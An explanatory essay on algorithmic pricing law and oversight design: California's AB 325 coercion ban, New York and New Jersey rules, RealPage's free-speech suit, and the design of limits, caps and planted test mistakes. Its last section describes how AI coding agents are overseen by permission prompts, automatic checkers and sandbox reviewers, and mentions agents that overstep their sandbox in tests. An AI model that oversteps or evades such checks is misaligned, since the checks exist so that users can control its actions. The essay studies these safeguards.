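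Rewards are the most disputed version of such a contract. Suppose a vendor charges $4 per apartment each month, but only $3 to landlords that accept at least 80 percent of recommendations. A landlord with 300 apartments pays $300 more a month if its acceptance rate falls to 79 percent. The committee's examples of coercion include withholding a financial benefit, and AB 325's sponsors complained specifically about incentives that are hard to refuse, though few people would call a discount coercion. If the vendor instead charged $3 and added a $1 surcharge for low acceptance, every landlord would pay the same as before. A court that banned the surcharge but allowed the discount would let vendors avoid the law by rewording their price lists.

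The ban also applies to companies that use the software, including those that pressure other businesses to follow its prices. The committee's example is a seller that uses an algorithm to control resale prices. A hotel chain that punished independently owned franchises for overriding recommended rates could face the same claim. A landlord that orders its own employees to accept every price probably could not, because antitrust law generally treats a company and its staff as one actor.

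### Lawsuits and penalties

AB 325 also makes conspiracy cases easier to start. Suppose two landlords use the same software and both raise rents by 5 percent in one week. In federal court, renters must allege more than the matching increases, including facts that point to an agreement, because each landlord might have acted alone. California complaints must still make an agreement plausible, but they no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The rule applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, with or without an algorithm. Morgan Lewis (2026) says it "remains to be seen" whether federal judges hearing California claims will follow it.

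The easier standard helps a coercion claim less, because such a claim doesn't require a conspiracy. It might help indirectly by letting more cases reach discovery, where renters could obtain contracts, advisors' emails and records of what happened to clients that rejected too many prices.

People harmed by a violation can sue for three times their loss, even if they dealt with the violator only indirectly. If a vendor coerced 4C's landlord into charging $1,836 instead of $1,800, the renter would lose $432 over a year and could claim $1,296 from the vendor. She would have to prove that the rent would otherwise have been $1,800, which is hard when the only record of the manager's opinion is an accepted recommendation.

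Knowingly taking part in a conspiracy that violates the Cartwright Act is also a crime, and individuals face up to three years in prison. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum fines from $1 million to $6 million for companies and from $250,000 to $1 million for individuals. It also lets prosecutors seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the criminal provision refers to conspiracy, a vendor that acted alone in coercing a client could argue that only the civil remedies apply.

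Official guidance has been limited. In November 2025 the state's fuel-market watchdog, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, sent the gasoline industry a one-page letter titled *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). The letter quotes the coercion ban but does not explain it.

The law's first prominent test also concerns gasoline. On June 22, 2026, California drivers sued several fuel companies in federal court over Kalibrate, a program that recommends pump prices. Rico (2026) reported that the defendants include Marathon and Circle K and that the drivers call Kalibrate the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy. The drivers allege that the program added up to 22 cents per gallon of gasoline and 33 cents per gallon of diesel, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*. Walmart, another defendant, said it was reviewing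 the complaint.

The drivers sued only under the Cartwright Act and cited AB 325's conspiracy ban, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*. They allege that the stations handed their pricing decisions to Kalibrate's algorithm. This allegation suggests that the stations were willing clients. Because the case is in federal court, it may also settle whether the easier pleading rule applies there.

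The drivers' choice may point to a wider problem with the coercion ban. A customer who claims that the vendor forced the seller to raise prices treats the seller as a victim, even though the seller is often the richer defendant. The seller could sue the vendor, but it has little reason to if the higher prices made it money. The most likely plaintiff may be a landlord that the vendor pressured into asking $1,890 in rent while its apartments stood empty.

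### States that target shared data

New York's 2025 law on apartment rents applies whether or not anyone pressured the landlord. In force since December 15, 2025, it concerns software with a "coordinating function", which the law firm HSF Kramer (2025) breaks into three parts: collecting information such as rents, supply or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyzing it by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents based on such recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*).

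Suppose 4C's manager studies the recommended rent of $1,836, decides it is right and accepts it without pressure from anyone. In California that is legal unless the landlord is part of a conspiracy. In New York, the landlord has broken the law as written if it knows the software pools several landlords' data. A better approval screen wouldn't change that, and rejecting some recommendations wouldn't excuse the landlord for following others. It is unclear whether a manager who sees $1,836 and enters $1,815 has set a rent "based on" the recommendation.

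New Jersey's FAIR Act, which Governor Mikie Sherrill signed on July 20, 2026, also uses the concept of a coordinating function. It bars owners from using software or an outside coordinator to perform one, according to DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026). DLA Piper counts New Jersey as the fourth state to regulate such tools expressly. The act also requires the attorney general to set up a web page for complaints, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

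| | California | New York | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All | Apartments | Apartments |
| What makes the software's use illegal | A conspiracy or coercion | Rents based on recommendations from pooled landlord data | Use for a coordinating function |
| Does it matter that the landlord decided freely? | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Partly blocked | Takes effect July 1, 2027 |

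Neither California's coercion ban nor New York's rule for landlords would apply to a vendor that used only the client's own data and fined the client for every recommended price it rejected. California's ban applies only when the software uses competitors' data, and New York's rule applies only when it uses data from at least two landlords. Both laws are meant to protect competition between sellers, so they protect a manager's freedom to set prices only where losing it could align competitors' prices. Older antitrust law on coerced dealers might still apply to such a vendor.

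### RealPage's free-speech challenge

RealPage sued to block New York's law before it took effect. In its brief, RealPage (2025) calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that a recommended rent is speech protected by the First Amendment. The state's attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct, not protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

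On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the provision about landlords who set rents based on recommendations. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them. A state may restrict such speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose, and she thought RealPage was likely to show that this provision failed the test. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she called the question close and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win.

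New York has asked the judge to reconsider. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage opposes the request. Her ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind courts in New Jersey, but a vendor could make the same argument against that state's law. The prospect of litigation can be enough to delay a rule. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, over its ban on rent-setting software, and in June 2025 the city voted to pause the ban until March 2026 to avoid a costly legal battle (Shelterforce, 2025).

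California's coercion ban should be easier to defend against this First Amendment objection, because a vendor can still recommend $1,836 and explain why. The vendor breaks the law only by forcing the landlord to adopt that price. But an advisor's phone call is also speech, so if a court read "coerces" broadly enough to cover persistent persuasion, the vendor could raise the same objection. This gives judges a reason to require a threat or a penalty, and under that reading most of the override friction in pricing software would be legal.

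### A European test based on reliance

European data-protection law offers a different way to decide whether a person or a program made a decision. It gives people in the EU a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without that ruling, neither SCHUFA nor the bank might have been answerable for the automated part.

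The ruling protects individuals against decisions about themselves, so it wouldn't normally cover a rent offered to everyone who asks about 4C. But under a similar test for pricing software, a court would look at how closely final prices followed the recommendations, even for a landlord that accepted 97 percent of them without any pressure. Under California's coercion ban, that acceptance rate wouldn't be enough to prove coercion, and the court would need to know how the vendor treated clients that rejected its recommendations.

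## Limits set in advance compared with approval of each price

Even without coercion, a landlord has to decide how to supervise its pricing software. A person can approve each price, or the landlord can set limits in advance and let the software publish any price within them. Limits save almost all the time that approving prices takes every morning, but a series of small permitted changes can add up to a rent that nobody would have approved.

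### A 10 percent increase in eight days

Suppose a floor plan has rented for $2,000 for at least a week, and the software now recommends $2,200 every day. The landlord uses RealPage's old default limits of 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, and nobody intervenes. This example assumes that the weekly limit compares each new rent with the rent seven days earlier.

| Day | Ordinary auto-accept | Partial auto-accept | What holds the partial increase back |
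|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | – |
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,060 | Daily limit |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,121.80 | Daily limit |
| 3 to 7 | $2,000 | $2,160 | Weekly limit |
| 8 | $2,000 | $2,200 | Nothing |

Ordinary auto-accept sends the 10 percent increase to the manager because it exceeds both limits, and the rent stays at $2,000 until she decides. Partial auto-accept starts raising the rent at once. On the eighth day, the rent from a week earlier is $2,060 instead of $2,000, so the limits allow the last $40. The rent then reaches the recommended $2,200, and the manager has nothing left to approve. A renter who signs that day pays $2,400 more over a year than one who signed before the increases began.

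The limits slow an increase down but never stop it. If the recommendation kept climbing, the rent could rise by 8 percent every week, and after four weeks it would be

$2,000 × 1.08⁴ ≈ $2,721

which is an increase of about 36 percent. The weekly limit still helps, because 3 percent a day on its own would more than double the rent in that time. A sound model would rarely recommend a 36 percent increase in a month, but a model working from a wrong count of vacant apartments might.

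Ordinary auto-accept has the same weakness if the software changes the price in small steps. An increase of 1 percent a day adds up to only 7.2 percent in a week, so it never reaches either limit. After four weeks the rent is $2,643, or 32 percent higher, without anyone's approval, even though a single 4 percent increase would have required it.

The effect of a weekly limit also depends on how the software measures a week. The Department of Justice describes RealPage's limit only as a "weekly change". If the limit started afresh each Monday, the rent could rise by 8 percent between Friday and Sunday and by another 8 percent between Monday and Wednesday, for a total of 16.6 percent in six days. This is about twice what the seven-day comparison allows.

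### Repairing the limits

The most useful repair is a cap on the total change since a person last reviewed the price. If r is the rent she last reviewed, p is the new rent and L is the cap, the software may publish p only if

|p − r| ≤ L × r

With a cap of 5 percent, partial auto-accept raises the $2,000 rent to $2,060 and then to $2,100, where it stays until someone reviews it. The cap also applies to gradual increases, so a rent that rises by 1 percent a day needs approval on the fifth day.

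Reviewing a rent only after it has moved 5 percent takes little time. Suppose a building has 30 floor plans and each rent moves that much every two months. The manager would review 180 prices a year, compared with 7,500 if she approved all 30 on each of 250 working days.

How well the cap works depends on how carefully the manager reviews prices before it resets. If she clicks "accept all" once a week without reading, the software can raise the rent 5 percent each time, or almost 22 percent in four weeks. The software should reset the cap only when she has opened that price and seen the total change. A line such as "$2,100, up 5 percent since you last reviewed it on March 3" is more informative than a comparison with yesterday's rent, which may be identical.

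Limits can also go out of date. A landlord that allows increases of 3 percent a day during the busy summer leasing season may not want them in November, but the setting stays until someone changes it. An expiry date after, say, 90 days would prompt someone to review the limits. The designer then has to choose what happens if nobody renews them. Switching auto-accept off would freeze rents until a manager approved new ones, and waiting for a busy manager's approval was costly for the hotels. Tightening the limits to 1 percent a day would be a milder fallback.

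Unequal limits on increases and decreases favor one direction even when the software's recommendations don't. If the only limits are 3 percent a day on increases and 1 percent a day on decreases, partial auto-accept takes four days to raise a rent from $2,000 to $2,200 and ten days to bring it back down. The Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage requires the company's own limits on recommendations to be symmetric, but a landlord can still choose unequal limits for auto-accept. Equal limits would at least let the software reverse a mistaken increase about as fast as it made it.

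An alert would help when a limit repeatedly keeps the software from setting the rent it recommends. In the example, one of the two limits does this every day for seven days, which suggests that either the recommendation or the limit is wrong. An alert after two days would reach the manager when the rent was $2,121.80. The alert can't replace the cap on total change, because it would miss the drift of 1 percent a day, which never reaches a limit.

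### Minimum and maximum prices on Amazon

Many sellers on Amazon use repricing software, which changes their prices automatically when competitors change theirs. Amazon includes a tool called Automate Pricing in its Professional selling plan. The seller picks a rule, such as matching the lowest price on the site or cutting the price of a product that isn't selling, and the tool applies it in near real time. The seller must set a minimum price for each product and can also set a maximum.

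The example in Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API*, a guide for developers, has a minimum of $70 and a maximum of $130. Like the bounds in most hotel software, these don't restrict the size of a change, but no number of updates can take the price below $70. The percentage limits in the apartment example prevented a sudden jump but didn't limit how far the rent could eventually move. A landlord could combine the daily and weekly limits with a maximum rent of $2,100.

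Amazon requires only a minimum price, which protects the seller from losing money on a sale. Shoppers have more reason to care about the maximum. Amazon's fair-pricing policy requires sellers to avoid excessive prices, but unlike a maximum, it doesn't stop a price from going live.

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described watching the prices of new copies of an out-of-print book on fruit flies, which two sellers' software set without a maximum. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second's. The second seller's software then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268.

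At that rate, a copy priced at $135 passes $500 on the sixth day and $23 million on the fifty-first. The higher of the two prices reached $23,698,655.93 before one seller's price dropped to $106.23. Each rule made some sense on its own. The first kept its seller slightly cheaper than the other, and Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and charged more to cover the cost of buying it elsewhere. A maximum of $500 at either seller would have stopped the increases within a week.

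### When the minimum fails

RepricerExpress, a program used by sellers on Amazon's British site, cut the prices of many products to as little as a penny between 7 and 8 p.m. on December 12, 2014. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that one video-game retailer, Go2Games, had shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reported that another seller complained of losing stock worth $15,000 within 40 minutes.

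According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, RepricerExpress set prices below sellers' minimums despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. Fortune blamed a loop in which automatic price cuts triggered further cuts, but Channel 4 News reported three days after the failure that the cause was still unclear. Whatever the cause, a minimum set inside the pricing program can fail along with the program.

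Amazon had recently added its own minimum and maximum price fields, and Practical Ecommerce suggested that Amazon might stop repricing programs from changing them. That would be a better design, because Amazon could then refuse a one-penny price sent by the repricing software. A landlord could get similar protection by storing its minimum and maximum rents in the property-management system that publishes its prices, where the pricing vendor can't edit those limits.

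A pricing mistake cost less when someone could still cancel the sale. Amazon said it had immediately canceled the vast majority of orders, but sellers that used its warehouses had no control over shipping, and some fast-delivery orders had already left. A signed lease is harder to cancel than an order still in a warehouse, so a landlord has more reason than an online seller to check a price before it goes live.

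A minimum can also apply to the wrong amount. In an undated forum thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, British sellers reported that Amazon's data had begun to include a shipping charge that customers weren't paying. Repricing programs subtracted the charge from item prices to stay competitive. One seller reported more than 300 sales of £6 items at 67p, with a loss of £2 to £3 on each. A £6 minimum on the total price would not have prevented this, because 67p plus a nonexistent shipping charge of £5.33 meets it. The seller needed a minimum on the amount it would receive.

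Even a correct minimum becomes wrong when costs change. Amazon raised its warehouse and delivery fees in January 2026, by 25 cents for small items priced between $10 and $50, according to *Amazon repricing mistakes 2026*, a blog post by a repricing vendor. A seller whose minimum left a profit of 20 cents would now lose 5 cents on every sale at that price. The vendor was promoting a feature that recalculates the minimum from current costs, but the advice is sound. If the software has current cost data, recalculating a limit is better than letting it expire.

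### Forty recommendations before the office opens

Limits keep out extreme prices, but the software can still be wrong within the wide range they allow. A landlord may therefore want a person to review each price, and the design of the screen affects how many mistakes that person finds.

Suppose a manager has 40 recommendations each morning, four of them wrong. If she skims a price for three seconds, she catches one mistake in eight. If she considers it for 15 seconds, she catches half. If she first works out her own price, she needs 90 seconds and catches three-quarters. These figures are invented, and the comparison below depends on them:

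| Design | Minutes needed | Mistakes caught, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skim the list, then accept everything in bulk | 2 | 0.5 |
| One click per price, to accept it or keep yesterday's | 10 | 2.0 |
| The same, but with her own price first on eight floor plans chosen at random | 20 | 2.2 |
| One click per price, with two planted mistakes added | 10.5 | 2.0, or more if the tests keep her alert |

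Moving from bulk acceptance to one click per price takes eight more minutes and catches 1.5 more mistakes, or about one for every five extra minutes, assuming she uses the time to think. Requiring the same effort to accept or reject a price removes the penalty for rejecting it, but she could still click "accept" 40 times without reading. The table also leaves out good recommendations that she would wrongly reject.

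Asking the landlord for her own price on eight floor plans a day adds ten minutes and catches 0.2 more mistakes. At 50 minutes per mistake, this is a poor way to find errors but a good way to measure the software's influence. Over 20 working days, it produces 160 prices that she chose before seeing the recommendations. If those prices average $25 below the software's, while she accepts nearly every recommendation on the other floor plans, she is probably not applying the same judgment to those floor plans. The software has to choose the eight floor plans at random, since she might otherwise pick the easiest ones. As the earlier experiments suggest, her first prices may also move closer to the recommendations as she learns to predict them.

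### Planted mistakes

A planted mistake is a wrong recommendation that the software inserts to test whether the manager notices. For example, it might recommend a 6 percent rent increase for a floor plan that has gone three weeks without an application. If she accepts the increase, the software displays a message that it was a test and leaves the rent unchanged.

Airports use the same method. In threat image projection, X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners become more likely to judge a bag safe, and they miss more threats. Planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Many airports also use the images to measure performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at these airports who detect too few of the images must retrain and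 pass a test before they return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined how convincing these images were at one European airport, where screeners detected 88 percent of the planted threats. Fifty-one of the airport's screeners rated 600 of the images, a sample that deliberately included extra missed threats. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 34 percent of the images looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. In others, the image was clean but the situation was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

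Screeners who recognize such images may learn to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a threat. Their scores would then overstate how well they detect real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still thought the method served its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic, but they didn't test whether planted images help screeners find more real threats.

If a landlord plants wrong rents in its pricing software to test whether managers catch them, a rent of $18,000 would be too obvious to be a realistic test. The landlord could make more realistic tests from past mistakes that its managers eventually noticed, with the apartment and date changed. The planted mistakes would also have to vary in size, because a manager who catches every 6 percent error may miss every 2 percent one.

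The landlord can use the tests to estimate how many real mistakes get through. Suppose the manager catches 26 of 40 planted mistakes in a month, or 65 percent, and a later review finds that she also rejected 30 real mistakes by the software. If she catches both types equally often, there were about 46 real mistakes (30 ÷ 0.65), and about 16 of them became rents. With only 40 tests, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 percent, so she could have missed from about 8 to 30 mistakes. After one week the landlord would have ten tests, too few to tell much about one manager.

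Someone also has to count the good recommendations that managers reject, because a manager who knows that her boss will see her score could catch every planted mistake by rejecting every unusual price. The landlord should choose the tests itself, since a vendor that wants to show that its approval screen works has a reason to plant mistakes that are easy to catch.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

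Some of the best current data on repeated approval come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a person's computer. By default, many of these agents stopped to ask permission before certain actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Most individual commands are probably harmless, which explains part of the difference. Plans also come less often and cover larger decisions, so users may have more reason to read them. A landlord could similarly ask a manager to approve a month's pricing plan for each floor plan,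 with a target occupancy and a maximum rent, instead of 20 separate daily prices.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused. About 17 percent of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

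The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the test may understate how careful people are. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its product. Still, the figures are a warning about the one-click-per-price design. If the property manager did no better than the testers, she would catch about one mistake every two mornings instead of two every morning, and would spend ten minutes each morning doing it.

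Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, sends each action to a separate automatic checker, which blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. The checker blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining both checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. An alert when a price limit binds repeatedly applies the same idea.

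OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. As Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. A second AI agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from inside the company, this happened:

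| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The reviewing agent approved 99 percent of the requests it saw, compared with 97 percent for Claude Code's users. Yet in OpenAI's tests with artificial dangerous cases, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3 percent of those in which the agent under review had gone too far on its own. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Planted cases can show whether a reviewer who approves almost everything is being careful.

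Too many prompts can also leave people less protected than a few would. Trębacz and colleagues found that some frustrated users wrote rules allowing any command that began with "python", and such commands could do almost anything. Others can switch to a mode with no sandbox. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Similarly, a landlord that requires approval of every $5 rent change may drive its managers to use auto-accept with very wide limits.

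An automatic checker would probably work less well for rents than for computer commands, because a rent of $1,836 looks much like one of $1,790, while a command to delete a company's database is recognizably dangerous before it runs. A checker could still catch an increase on a floor plan with no applications, or a rent that has risen 20 percent since anyone reviewed it. It should use a separate source of data if possible, because a checker that reads the same wrong vacancy count as the pricing model will miss the error. Neither AI company treats its checker as a guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

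Most payments by AI agents still require the user to approve each transaction. Stripe, a payments company, lets people connect an agent to its Link wallet, which issues a one-time card for each task and has the user approve each payment. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, also has its user approve the total of every purchase, and for some businesses it receives a virtual card that works only for that purchase, according to Stripe. Because the limit is on the card and not in the agent, a fault in the agent can't bypass it the way RepricerExpress bypassed its sellers' minimum prices.

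The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments* reports that Stripe expects later versions of the wallet to let users set spending limits, or conditions under which an agent can pay without asking. As with rent limits, a limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per purchase without asking can spend $1,000 on 20 purchases, so the user would also need a cap on total spending since she last checked.
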